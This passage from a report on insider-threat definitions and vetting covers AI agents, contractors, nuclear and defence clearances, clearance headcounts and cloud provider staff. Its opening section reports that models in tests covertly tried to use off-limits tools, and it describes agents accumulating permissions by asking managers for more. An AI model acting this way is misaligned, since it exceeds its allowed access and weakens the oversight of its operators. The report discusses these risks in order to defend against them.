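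Security researchers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who lacks it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a proposal by Ji and colleagues to enforce limits on communication between agents without relying on the instructions given to each one. The bank could also give the agent access only to the record of the customer who is writing. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partners in four other countries similarly recommend limiting agents to low-risk tasks and strictly controlling their privileges.

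An AI agent might also misuse its access without an outsider's help. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models on government networks pose a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff. Pistillo and colleagues note that most US insider definitions refer to "a person" or "personnel", which leaves models out. In tests, models have covertly tried to use tools that were off limits, which is an attempt to give themselves access. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in artificial tests doesn't necessarily show what models will do in real work.

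Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute define a human insider in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) as a person whom an organisation trusts with access and who abuses, or intends to abuse, that trust in a way that could do harm. They say the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

But that definition, like the IAEA's "insider adversary", covers only those who betray trust, so a bank couldn't use it to decide which agents to list before anything went wrong. The change would be more useful in a definition based on access, such as the US government's "any person with authorized access". Even there, "entity" might not clearly cover AI agents. New York's regulation already defines a person as "any individual or entity", but its examples are organisations such as partnerships and corporations. Naming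 AI agents explicitly would be safer.

Martin and Mercer also compare the vetting and monitoring of staff with checks an organisation could make on AI models. Before giving a model access, it could read the developer's description of the model, much as it would read a CV, and test the model's honesty and resistance to manipulation. A body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep records of models' past wrongdoing, as a rough equivalent of criminal records. Once the model is in use, the organisation could monitor it for unusual behaviour and have models from other companies check its output, as colleagues might notice something wrong with a person.

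Martin and Mercer accept that the comparison is loose, but in one respect vetting could work better for AI than for people. A bank can test a model with thousands of simulated opportunities to steal, which it could hardly do with a job applicant. The results may still mislead if the model behaves differently in real work, so the bank would also need to limit and monitor the model's access.

They also warn that AI systems could accumulate access, as employees do when they change jobs and keep their old permissions. An agent might tell a manager that it can't finish a task without another permission, and the manager might grant it. Ordinary access reviews may not catch this. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that these reviews rely on managers and employees to confirm what access people need, so agents' access goes unreviewed. A bank could make one person responsible for approving each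 agent's permissions and closing its account when the work ends, and should count that person as a privileged insider too.

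## Contractors, suppliers and former staff

Many of the people who can reach an organisation's assets work for someone else. A rule can treat a supplier's employee as the organisation's own, make the supplier responsible for her, or exclude her from the definition while someone escorts or supervises her. US nuclear plants rely mainly on the first approach and US defence contracts on the second, but both also exclude some people who are supervised.

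### Counting contractors as staff

When a US nuclear plant shuts down to refuel, it brings in hundreds of temporary workers. Under section 73.56 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor's welder who needs unescorted access faces the same investigation and psychological assessment as a welder on the plant's payroll. The plant may also put other suppliers' employees through these checks when the rule doesn't require it.

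When a supplier sends a welder to a nuclear plant, the supplier may do much of the vetting, and the licence holder can accept all or part of the supplier's vetting programme. But only the licence holder may grant the welder unescorted access. This division is sensible because the supplier is paid for sending workers and loses money when one fails a check.

The licence holder also remains responsible for the quality of the supplier's vetting. It must audit its whole programme about every 24 months, and any vetting services from contractors who work off site or without its daily supervision about every 12 months. Its contracts must let its auditors arrive unannounced and take away copies of documents. Even so, if a supplier sends 600 workers in the year between audits and its screener skips the checks on one in fifty, 12 unchecked people could have badges before an auditor notices.

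The IAEA also counts inspectors and first responders as potential insider threats. In the United States, however, a plant must give unescorted access to anyone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has certified as suitable. This is probably the right rule, because an operator that could refuse inspectors could keep out the ones most likely to find problems. But it means that some of the plant's privileged insiders are people it has not chosen or vetted. Outside evaluators at AI companies raise the same difficulty.

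Firefighters are even harder to vet, because an investigation can take weeks and a fire crew is needed immediately. The American list of people who may enter each vital area applies only in "non-emergency conditions", so a fire crew need not be on it. A saboteur in the crew would have to wait for a fire or start one. The IAEA recommends that operators set access rules for emergencies in advance, which allows them to decide who will accompany the crew and what to check afterwards.

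### Clearing the company

Defence contracting rules place more responsibility on the employer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), or Part 117, sets the rules for companies that handle US classified information. In Part 117, "contractor" always means the organisation rather than an individual worker, and the government assesses the organisation before any of its employees can see classified material.

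A small firm that wants to write radar software for the US Navy needs a facility clearance. Despite its name, this is a finding that the company is eligible for access to classified information up to a certain level. The firm can't apply for one itself, so a government agency or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it. The firm must have a real need for the information, be organised under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, have a record of honest dealing, and be free of foreign control that would make its access contrary to the national interest.

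Three roles in the firm always require a personal clearance at the company's own level:

- the senior management official, who has ultimate authority over the firm's operations
- the facility security officer, who directs its security measures
- the senior official in charge of its insider-threat programme

Under this role test, the head of the radar firm needs a clearance even if she never opens a classified file, because she can decide how well the firm protects such files.

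Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures*, section 117.7, the government can also require clearances for other people who may have influence over the firm, such as a majority shareholder or a finance director, or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. To exclude someone, the board has to affirm that the person will not need or have access to it and does not hold a position from which they could harm the firm's work on classified contracts.

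The second half of that statement is more demanding. A firm can easily keep its finance director away from radar designs, but it may find it harder to argue that she can't affect the contract if she decides whether to pay for a new alarm. This resolution has to cover both access and influence, unlike a bank's resolution excluding vice presidents from policymaking.

### Clearing the workers

The company answers for its workers, but the government decides whether each of them is eligible. The company chooses whom to put forward, gives access to those who are eligible and have a need to know, and reports anything worrying it learns about them. It must put forward as few people as it can, and it may not build up a "cache of cleared employees" in case it wins more work.

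The radar firm may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants. If it hires another company to test the software and the testers need classified information, that company must have its own facility clearance. The radar firm's clearance must be at least as high as the testing company's, even if only the testers will see anything classified. Each company is responsible for its own staff and must report signs that a company it has hired can't protect classified information.

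A self-employed consultant usually has no such company, so Part 117 treats her, for security purposes, as an employee of the firm that hires her. She may use classified information only on that firm's premises or on authorised visits. If two people did identical work for the radar firm, one as a consultant and the other through the testing company, different organisations would be responsible for them.

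The duty to look for insider threats came later. In September 2013 a subcontractor's employee with a Secret clearance shot and killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. DCSA's *Insider Threat* describes how the government responded by requiring cleared companies, from May 2016, to appoint a senior official, train cleared employees, put controls on classified computers, and gather and report information that points to a threat. Cleared nuclear licensees must also monitor what users do on classified systems, according to the NRC's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*.

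Part 117 counts only "cleared contractor personnel" as insiders, while the government's definition for its own agencies covers "any person" with authorised access. An email administrator at a radar firm who has no clearance and does no classified work is not an insider under Part 117, though she would be if she did the same job at the Navy. She could still read enough ordinary messages to learn who works on the radar, who is unhappy and who is about to travel abroad.

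The difference is partly justified, because the government has less right to know about the private lives of people who never handle its secrets. But a company that watched only its cleared staff would miss some of the people best placed to help a spy recruit those staff.

### Escorts, guards and delivery drivers

When a plant escorts a repairer instead of vetting him, the IAEA recommends that the escort know which areas and systems the repairer may enter or use, and what he may do there. An escort who knows only the way to the pump room can stop the repairer from wandering off, but not from damaging the pump.

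The IAEA also warns that escorting does not protect computer systems well enough. An escort can see a technician typing but may not be able to tell a routine command from one that copies a password file. To do so, she would need to know nearly as much as the technician, and the plant could then have her do the work instead. Escorts for foreign cloud engineers raise the same problem.

The American nuclear rule does not let a plant admit someone under escort if another plant has refused them access, or if their earlier access ended on unfavourable terms. Otherwise, a worker dismissed from one plant for tampering with equipment could enter another as an escorted visitor. This restriction depends on plants sharing their records, which they are required to do.

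Part 117 applies even to people who don't need classified information for their work, if the contractor can't reasonably prevent them from seeing or overhearing it. But the company can keep some workers away from it because of their duties. For example, guards responding to an alarm at an office that stores classified papers need clearances only if they have the ability and responsibility to get into the room or container, such as when they hold the keys. A guard without keys can wait outside for a cleared colleague.

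Delivery companies are a more surprising exception. With government approval, a contractor may send Secret documents within the United States by certain overnight delivery services, whose staff handle them without needing a clearance. The rules rely instead on tracking, intact packaging and a cleared recipient. This is reasonable for paper, because the recipient will notice if an envelope is torn or missing, but it would be a poor model for anything a driver could copy without opening the envelope.

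### When a bank's contractor falls under the employment ban

Section 19, the US ban on people with certain convictions working in banks, covers every employee but only some contractors. The FDIC's *Fair Hiring in Banking Act* (2024), a rule that took effect that October, explains that an independent contractor typically has no relationship with the bank beyond the contracted work. The ban applies to a contractor who also "influences or controls the management or affairs" of the bank. The Code of Federal Regulations has parallel wording for credit unions.

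A consultant who decides which loans a failing bank should sell would probably meet this test. A supplier's database administrator could alter an outgoing $5 million payment, but she probably would not meet the test, because it is based on power over decisions rather than records.

The FDIC does count "de facto employees", applying the general standards of employment law. If the administrator has worked in the bank's office for six years, using its equipment and taking orders from its managers, the ban may cover her whatever her contract calls her. But the ban applies only to individuals, so a conviction of the supplier company would not trigger it.

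The underlying statute, part of which BankersOnline reproduces, also covers other contractors, but only those who knowingly or recklessly take part in violations. This definition is useful for punishing an accountant who helped conceal a fraud, but it can't help a bank decide whom to give access, because a contractor meets it only by taking part in a violation.

Outsourcing can therefore narrow the ban unintentionally. If a bank moves 40 database administrators to a supplier, most or all of them may fall outside the ban while keeping the same access. The bank can and should still require criminal record checks in its contract with the supplier.

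### Two thefts through suppliers

C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian banks and payment companies to the central bank's payment systems. In mid-2025 thieves used its connection to take money from reserve accounts, which financial institutions hold at the central bank to settle payments with one another. São Paulo police arrested one of C&M's IT employees and accused him of selling his login credentials to the thieves and helping them get into the system. The police said he had received about 15,000 reais (roughly $2,800).

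According to police, one institution, BMP, lost 541 million reais, or about $100 million. That is about 36,000 times what the employee allegedly received. Estimates of the total loss, including other institutions, were around 800 million reais.

The C&M employee would not have been on any bank's list of its own staff. A rule covering everyone at every supplier would have included him, but also people with no relevant access, such as C&M's receptionist. Each bank would have done better to ask C&M which people or accounts could send instructions in the bank's name, and whether any of them could do so alone. Vetting him when C&M hired him might not have helped much.

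In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid support workers outside the United States to copy customer information from its internal systems. The workers had access to those systems for their jobs, but the case did not involve direct access to money. Reuters reported that at least part of the breach took place at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, where an employee in Indore, India, was caught photographing her work computer with her phone.

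The criminals obtained names, addresses, the last four digits of social security numbers, images of identity documents and account balances, but no passwords or private keys. They could use these details to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet, but Coinbase refused to pay. Coinbase reported that the breach affected 69,461 people and estimated that remediation and customer reimbursements would cost $180 million to $400 million.

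A support worker normally looks up one customer at a time, like the shop cashiers whom the payment card standard doesn't require companies to screen. But small amounts of access add up when several workers sell it. Ten workers who each copied 200 records a day could collect 69,461 in about 35 working days. In the preceding months, Coinbase's monitoring had detected staff looking at data without a business reason, and the company had dismissed them, but by then the criminals had the data they needed. Limiting how many customers each worker could look up in a day, and showing only the details needed for the call, would have made the bribes less worthwhile.

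### What people take with them

The IAEA's advice to cancel access when a job or contract ends is harder to apply to contractors who come and go. The American nuclear rule deals with this by reducing the checks for people who return soon. If the welder's access ended on good terms, the requirements depend mainly on how long she has been away:

| Time since access ended | Main requirements for its return |
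|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | Her consent, a personal history and proof of identity |
| 31 to 365 days | An employment check, which may follow within five business days of her return |
| More than a year but less than three | An employment check covering the gap, and a new psychological assessment |
| Three years or more | The full initial process |

The welder can therefore finish at one plant and start at another three weeks later with very little new vetting. This is a fair compromise, because repeating the whole investigation for every job would add little. The plant must also end a worker's unescorted access if she spends more than 30 continuous days outside an approved programme, even if her contract is still running.

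In defence work, a cleared company must debrief employees when they leave, lose their eligibility or no longer need access. The University of Central Florida's *Security Debriefing* is meant mainly to remind people of their continuing duty to protect what they learned. Their non-disclosure agreement is with the government rather than the employer, so it doesn't end with the job. But former staff still have the knowledge. A plant can change its alarm codes the day an operator leaves, but what she knows about gaps in camera coverage stays useful until the plant moves its cameras.

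The definitions differ on whether someone who has left is still an insider. CERT's and CISA's include people who used to have access, while the IAEA's, the US government's and Part 117's cover only people who have it now. The wider definitions are more useful for investigating a theft, since a former employee is an obvious suspect. They are less useful for vetting, because an employer has little power to keep checking on people after they leave.

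Under Part 117, a contractor that learns a cleared employee has been selling information must report this even if it dismisses him. Without that report, he might take his clearance and a good reference to another company.

When its contract ends, a company must return the government's classified material, but it may keep copies for up to two years, with the same protections, unless the agency objects. Eighteen months after the radar project finishes, the people who wrote the software may all have moved to other work while the designs are still in the firm's safe. A list of the project's current staff would then leave out whoever has the combination to that safe.

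## How the headcount changes with the definition

US security clearances show fairly well how a headcount depends on the definition, because the government has counted roughly the same people in several ways and published the results. On 1 October 2019, 4.2 million people were eligible for access to US classified information. About 2.9 million of them actually had access, including 1.3 million at Top Secret level. Someone could give either of the first two figures as the number of people with a clearance, although the first is over 40 percent larger.

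### From 2.4 million to 4.9 million

Until 2011 there were only estimates of how many people held US security clearances. In 2009 GAO told Congress that the number was about 2.4 million, not counting some people who worked in intelligence. ODNI promised a definite number by February 2011 but missed the date. That May, the Federation of American Scientists' *Total Number of Security Clearances Still Unknown* (2011) gave the likely total as around 2.5 million.

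That September, ODNI's *Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2011) put the number at 4,266,091 on 1 October 2010. Its figures for a year earlier add up to 4.22 million, so GAO's estimate was about 1.8 million too low in the year GAO made it. GAO had left out intelligence staff, but they explain only a little of the gap, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* estimates that there were one or two hundred thousand of them. The Washington Post had also underestimated the number of Top Secret clearances, putting it at 854,000 in 2010, when ODNI counted 1,419,051.

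For the next edition of its *Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, ODNI changed its count to include everyone whom an agency had found eligible, whether or not they had access. It also recounted the previous year on this basis, which raised the total for 1 October 2010 from 4,266,091 to 4,708,241, although nobody had gained or lost a clearance. By October 2012 the total had reached 4,917,751.

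The whole increase, in millions, breaks down like this:

| Step | People (millions) |
|---|---|
| GAO's estimate, 2009 | 2.40 |
| Counting records instead of estimating | +1.82 |
| Growth, October 2009 to October 2010 | +0.05 |
| Counting everyone eligible | +0.44 |
| Growth, October 2010 to October 2012 | +0.21 |
| ODNI's count, October 2012 | 4.92 |

Only about a tenth of the increase came from growth in the number of cleared people, and the rest from better counting and a wider definition.

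Of the 442,150 people the new definition added, fewer than 18,000 were at the Top Secret level, and the rest were at Confidential or Secret. ODNI's explanation is that the Defense Department finds people eligible before they need access so that it can move them quickly. A soldier might be eligible for Secret information for years without seeing any, but her unit could give her access at any time without another investigation.

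The original count of 4.27 million probably included many people who never had access, although the Federation of American Scientists (2012) described it as a count of people with access. ODNI later reported that only 3.12 million people had access in October 2012, and it is much less likely that more than a million people lost their access in two years.

A contract test would have been hard to apply to the same records, because they didn't show whether 367,317 people in the first count, or about one in twelve, were government employees or contractors.

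### The newest totals

The 2019 figures come from ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), which separates eligibility from access at each level:

| Level | Eligible | With access | Share with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential or Secret | 2,859,877 | 1,697,798 | 59% |
| Top Secret | 1,384,060 | 1,251,958 | 90% |
| Total | 4,243,937 | 2,949,756 | 70% |

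A figure of 1.3 million for Top Secret is correct for people with access, but about 1.4 million are eligible. The definition makes much less difference at this level, presumably because agencies are reluctant to pay for the more expensive investigation unless somebody needs it.

In a footnote to its 2025 audit, GAO gives a more recent total for the whole government of about 5.4 million on 1 October 2022. This includes people who are eligible only for a sensitive post, such as the accounting and grocery jobs in the *Conyers* case. Another change in definition may therefore explain some of the apparent increase of 1.2 million since 2019.

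Newer figures from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, cover the Defense Department alone. They put the department's eligible population at roughly 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026, up from 4.6 million in fiscal 2021. More than 3 million of the 5.5 million had no access. The number with access had stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 million for several years, so nearly all of the growth was in eligible people without access.

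The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, charts the department's figures in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council attributes the latest growth to a surge in hiring for the armed forces and federal law enforcement. The chart includes people who have left their jobs but are still eligible, and it excludes four intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

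ODNI prefers to count people who are eligible for access, because the number who actually have it can change a lot within a year. Counting eligibility is reasonable for planning investigations, since every eligible person has been through one. The number with access is a much better estimate of how many people could leak a secret this week, but it is still too high for any particular secret because need-to-know rules limit who can see it.

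### What the auditors could and couldn't check

All these totals depend on agencies' records, and GAO found serious problems with them. It examined 305 statistics that seven agencies had to report to ODNI for April to June 2024 and found 191 (63 percent) unreliable, with 118 inaccurate and 73 incomplete.

The results were worse for the number of cleared people. Agencies enter four of these totals, for government employees and contractors at Secret and at Top Secret, in two separate places. The two entries should match, but five of the seven agencies entered different numbers. Of the 28 totals, 14 were inaccurate and 10 were incomplete. The other four had no problems, and all came from the General Services Administration, which runs federal buildings.

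Many of the mismatches were large. GAO measured them as:

error = difference between the two numbers ÷ their average × 100

On this scale, an error of 50 percent means one number is about 1.7 times the other, and an error of 100 percent means it is three times the other. Nine of the 14 inaccurate totals were out by at least 50 percent, and three of those nine by at least 100 percent.

When two totals conflicted, GAO couldn't tell which was right, or whether either was. Matching totals could also be wrong, since an agency could enter the same wrong number twice. For most of the other statistics, the auditors recalculated the figures from records of individual cases, but they couldn't check those records against what had happened. If an agency had carried out 25 investigations and recorded only ten, a reported total of ten would still have matched the records.

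The 63 percent is a share of statistics, not of people, so it doesn't mean that the 5.4 million total is off by nearly that much. It also isn't an estimate for the whole government, because GAO did not choose the seven agencies at random. But those agencies report on more than 90 percent of cleared people, so the problem isn't confined to a few small offices.

At least one discrepancy seems to have come from a difference in definition. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported 839 completed decisions on Top Secret clearances for contractors, while its case records showed 142. Its officials told GAO they had included decisions arising from continuous vetting, which ODNI's instructions left out.

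### People, jobs and records

Some people also appear in a count more than once, because someone cleared by two agencies may have a record in more than one database. ODNI removes most of the duplicates by matching details such as social security numbers, but one of its three databases doesn't provide them, so a few duplicates probably remain.

The effect is much larger at nuclear sites, where temporary workers move from plant to plant. According to the NRC, 166 licensees reported monitoring 133,240 people for radiation in 2024. The total fell by about a third, to 90,579, after adjusting for workers who had been at more than one site. These figures cover radiation monitoring rather than unescorted access, so they could leave out a network administrator who has access to plant systems but works far from the reactor. But a national total of people with unescorted access would also count some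 workers more than once if it added up each plant's list.

The gap is even bigger in British finance, where the 139,000 certified staff hold about 261,000 functions between them. Counting functions helps check that somebody is responsible for each one, but a count of people who could steal should include a trader with two certificates only once.

### The chance that somebody turns

The number of people matters because each one adds some risk. Suppose that in a given year each person has a chance p of turning, meaning that they start to misuse their position. If there are N people and they decide independently, the chance that nobody turns is (1−p)^N, so:

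chance that at least one person turns = 1 − (1−p)^N

The table uses p = 1 in 10,000 as an illustration. Nobody has measured the true figure, which surely differs between people and workplaces.

| People | Chance that at least one turns | Possible pairs | Chance that at least two turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 1,225 | 0.0012% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 124,750 | 0.12% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 12,497,500 | 9% |

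The chance that at least one insider turns rises almost in proportion to the headcount at first, then more slowly, because it can never exceed 100 percent. Time has the same effect as headcount, so if 50 people stay for ten years with the same yearly risk, the chance is 4.9 percent, the same as for 500 people in one year. Among the 2.9 million people who had access to classified information in 2019, the same yearly risk would give about 295 people turning in a year, so an organisation that large has to assume that some of its insiders have turned.

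One dishonest person can't defeat a two-person rule alone, so the number of possible pairs matters. A group of N people contains N(N−1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the headcount. Going from 50 people to 5,000 makes it about 80 times more likely that at least one person becomes dishonest, but more than 7,000 times more likely that at least two do. On these assumptions, a two-person rule therefore protects a small group much better than a large one. To defeat the rule, the two would still have to find each other and get assigned to the same task.

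The weakest assumption here, especially for pairs, is that people turn independently. Colleagues share grievances, a bad manager can upset a whole team, and someone who has turned may try to recruit a friend. Among 50 people, the chance that two turn independently is about 1 in 82,000. If anyone who turns has a one in ten chance of recruiting a colleague, the chance of a dishonest pair rises to about 1 in 2,000, which is still small but about 40 times higher.

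### A shorter list or less access

In the formula, N has to be the number of people who could do the harm. An organisation can easily use the number of people on its list of privileged insiders instead, and then narrowing the definition would appear to reduce the risk.

Suppose 500 people at a company can copy a valuable file, and all of them are on its list of privileged insiders. The company then redefines privileged insiders as people with administrator accounts, which 50 of them have. The other 450 come off the list but can still copy the file. With the new headcount, the formula gives 0.5 percent, but the true figure is still 4.9 percent.

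| | On the list | Able to copy the file | Chance that at least one turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 500 | 4.9% |
| Narrower definition | 50 | 500 | 4.9% |
| Access removed from 450 people | 50 | 50 | 0.5% |

The narrower definition could increase the risk. If the 450 people now face lighter checks, and this doubles their chance of turning to 2 in 10,000, the total rises to about 9 percent. Removing their access lowers the total to 0.5 percent, provided they have no indirect way of getting the file.

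In the year to October 2013, the number of people eligible for access to classified information rose by 232,628, while the number who had access fell by 27,064, according to ODNI's *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations*. ODNI took the fall as a sign that agencies were withdrawing access from people who no longer needed it. Counting only eligible people would have suggested that exposure had grown.

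A list can also shrink when someone removes outdated records. In the year to October 2015, the number of people who were eligible but had no access fell by 203,449, or 12.8 percent, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. ODNI linked the fall in eligibility to the Defense Department's efforts to improve its data. Deleting the record of an officer who retired years ago, for example, makes the count more accurate but doesn't change who has access.

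The proposal to abolish certification in British finance would go further and remove a whole list, but everyone on it could still do the same things.

### What a long list costs

Putting everyone with access on the list has drawbacks, and delay is the easiest to measure. Between April and June 2026, investigations took an average of 82 days for High Tier posts, against a goal of 45, and 57 days for Moderate Tier posts, against a goal of 15, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council's earlier method, which left out the slowest tenth of cases, would have given averages of 67 and 49 days.

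Agencies often deal with delay by letting people start work after a preliminary decision, based on quick checks such as fingerprints, while the investigation continues. About 80 percent of workers being vetted don't have to wait for the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council, although only about half of agencies had supplied data the quarter before. Starting early is sensible for most jobs. But if a longer list slows every investigation, more people will be working before their checks are finished, possibly including some of those who could do the most damage.

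Continuous vetting adds work after people start their jobs. The number of open cases resulting from its alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the same three months. Some of the alerts are accurate, but even an accurate alert about an arrest may be little help in predicting whether someone will leak secrets. The total backlog is 121,000 cases in one of the council's reports and more than 152,000 in the other, possibly because they count different kinds of case.

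Suppose 1 in 10,000 insiders turns against their employer each year, and a yearly check catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. A list of 5,000 people would produce about 50 false alarms and 0.4 real ones a year. A list of 50 would produce one false alarm every two years and a real one about every 250 years.

Both lists produce about 125 false alarms for each real one. A longer list worsens that ratio only if the people added are less likely to turn malicious than those already on it, but it always adds work. At ten hours per alarm, the longer list takes 500 hours a year to investigate and the shorter one takes five. An investigator who has cleared 49 people may also check the fiftieth less carefully.

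A broader definition also leaves less vetting time for each person. With 1,000 hours a year, a company can spend two hours on each of 500 people or 20 hours on each of 50. Concentrating on the 50 makes sense if they could do much more damage than the other 450, or do it with less chance of being noticed, but not if the others can copy the same file just as easily.

A company in that position would do better to remove access to the file from everyone who doesn't need it before deciding how to divide the hours among those who are left. Everyone who can still reach the file should stay on the list, but they needn't all have the same checks. US nuclear plants already do roughly this, with a basic investigation for everyone with unescorted access and closer attention for an inner group.

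Even a complete list helps only if someone acts on the alerts. ODNI asks agencies how long they take, on average, to remove a person's access after a confirmed alert that suggests an imminent threat. Six of the seven agencies GAO examined had incomplete data on this, including the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most of the government's investigations. Its computer systems don't record how long removal takes.

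## Cloud staff: when the provider's employees count

A company that keeps files with a cloud provider can list its own staff who can reach them, but it usually can't name the provider's staff who can. Suppose a shipbuilder stores unclassified drawings of a naval sonar on machines it rents in a provider's data centre. At least five kinds of provider staff might be able to get at the drawings:

- data-centre technicians, who install and repair the machines
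- host engineers, who maintain the software that divides each machine into "virtual machines" for different customers
- support engineers, who look into problems that customers report
- key-service administrators, who run the system that holds encryption keys
- release staff, who write, approve and send out changes to the provider's software

What the provider's employees can do depends largely on encryption. Providers normally encrypt data on disk and as it crosses a network, so anyone who copies it there also needs the key to read it. But a computer usually has to decrypt data before working on it, so while the shipbuilder's designers have a drawing open, there is a readable copy in the machine's memory.

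| Provider staff | Drawings on disk | Drawings crossing a network | Drawings in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre technicians | Can take the disk but can't read it without the key | Can tap a cable, with the same limit | Can touch the machine, and may be able to read its memory with special equipment |
| Host engineers | Can read them if the host does the decrypting | Can read them if the host does the decrypting | Can often read the memory of any virtual machine on the host |
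| Support engineers | Can see whatever the support tools show | Usually very little | May see them in a shared session, or in a copy of memory taken for diagnosis |
| Key-service administrators | May be able to get the key, but also need a copy of the data | The same | Usually nothing directly |
| Release staff | Can change the software so that it copies decrypted drawings | The same | The same |

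Working together, a technician and a key-service administrator could read a stolen disk that neither could read alone. Release staff are the easiest to overlook because they may never log in to a customer's machine.

The type of service matters too. If the shipbuilder rents only storage, it can encrypt the drawings before sending them. If it emails them through the provider's mail service, the provider's software has to read the messages to search and filter them, and more of the provider's staff can probably get access to them.

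### Citizenship and investigation in defence clouds

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency, sets the conditions for commercial clouds that hold defence data. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (January 2025 edition) says that providers don't normally approve their staff to see customers' data, but that staff could still gain access through their duties. It focuses mainly on staff who have access to defence information, or "the ability to gain access" to it, and on those whose duties can affect the security of the systems that hold it. That wording includes indirect access, so it should cover key-service administrators and release staff.

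The guide sorts data into impact levels, and uses the older five tiers of investigation, with Tier 5 the deepest:

| Impact level | Data | Staff who may have access | Minimum investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or otherwise uncontrolled | Any nationality | Tier 1 |
| 4 | Controlled but unclassified | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons" | Tier 2 |
| 5 | Controlled but unclassified, including some national security systems | The same as Level 4 | Tier 2 without access to customers' data, usually Tier 4 with it |
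| 6 | Classified up to Secret | US citizens | Tier 3, or Tier 5 if the effects could be government-wide |

"US persons" include permanent residents, so a Canadian engineer with a green card could work on the shipbuilder's drawings at Level 4 or 5, but one living in Toronto without a green card could not.

Supervision can lower the investigation requirement. A Level 5 administrator who gets limited access only for the task at hand needs just a Tier 2 investigation if a supervisor with a Tier 4 investigation oversees her. Janitors and repairers with no electronic access need Tier 2 to move around the equipment at Levels 4 and 5 without an escort. Nuclear plants treat visiting workers in much the same way, and the approach is reasonable as long as the supervisor understands the work.

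DISA has since widened the rule. The June 2026 edition counts all provider staff with access to the systems as administrators, according to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026). (DoW stands for Department of War, the Pentagon's newer name.) Tier 3 is now the baseline at Levels 4, 5 and 6. If a provider has 30 people in its administrators' group and another 200 who log in to read monitoring data or answer support requests, all 230 need at least Tier 3.

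InfusionPoints recommends counting people by "meaningful electronic access" rather than by job title or by whether their computer could technically connect. It recommends this even though it sells help with these assessments and so has some interest in a stricter reading. The word "meaningful" is open to interpretation. An analyst who sees only a graph of processor temperatures probably shouldn't count, but one whose logs sometimes contain customers' file names probably should.

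Tiers 2 and 3 are both becoming the Moderate Tier, so raising the baseline from Tier 2 to Tier 3 may make little difference to each investigation. The number of people who need an investigation matters more, because investigations at that level already take far longer than the government's goal. InfusionPoints wants the department to phase in the requirement, since providers can't control how long the government takes.

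Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services. Its personnel controls require the provider to give every post a risk rating, set screening criteria for it, and then screen people before giving them access. According to DISA's guide, FedRAMP leaves the customer agency to specify the type of investigation, so the same support engineer could face different checks for different agencies.

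A further control in FedRAMP's *Personnel Security* covers people who work for the provider's suppliers. Those suppliers must follow the provider's personnel security rules and notify the provider when someone with its badges, credentials or system privileges leaves or changes jobs. The provider must also document any nationality requirement for each type of account, or state that it has none. Customers can then see who might have an account, but this requirement doesn't restrict who can have one.

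### Who has the key

DISA counts staff who can reach the systems, whether or not the data on them is encrypted. By contrast, the FBI's security policy for criminal justice information requires fingerprint-based record checks for people who have unescorted access to that information unencrypted. The policy covers fingerprints, criminal histories and similar records that police forces obtain through the FBI.

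Suppose a police force encrypts its backups in its own building, keeps the key there and stores the backups in a commercial cloud. The provider's staff can't read the files, so none of them needs this check. If the provider also manages the key, staff who can use it need the check. If the force runs its live records database in the cloud, the machines there have to decrypt the records, so anyone at the provider who can access the decrypted copies needs the check too. The same technician could therefore need a check to work on the database but not on the backups.

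The US arms-export rules go further and can exempt a transfer. Normally, releasing technical data about a weapon to a foreign person counts as an export, even inside the United States. But under section 120.54 of Title 22 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sending or storing unclassified technical data is not an export if several conditions hold. The encryption must meet a set standard and be end-to-end, meaning the data stays encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party receives the means to decrypt it. The sender also must not intentionally send the data to, or store it in, Russia or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

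The shipbuilder could therefore store properly encrypted drawings in Ireland, and an Irish technician who replaced the disk would not have received an export. The exemption would not apply if the provider held the key, and it covers only sending, taking and storing data. This makes it a poor basis for letting foreign host engineers maintain a machine on which the shipbuilder's designers open the drawings.

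Whether someone holds the decryption key is a better guide to whether they could steal the drawings than which building they work in. But someone without the key could still sabotage the service, and the Pentagon depends on its clouds staying up, so it has a good reason to count staff who can't read any of the data as insiders.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

DISA's guide barred foreign persons from access at Impact Levels 4 and 5. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had nonetheless used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. The engineers told Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", what to type instead of logging in to the systems themselves.

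An engineer in China would file a request to do some work, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. On a video call, the engineer might explain that a firewall needed updating and send the commands. The escort then pasted them into the government's system, often after only a limited review.

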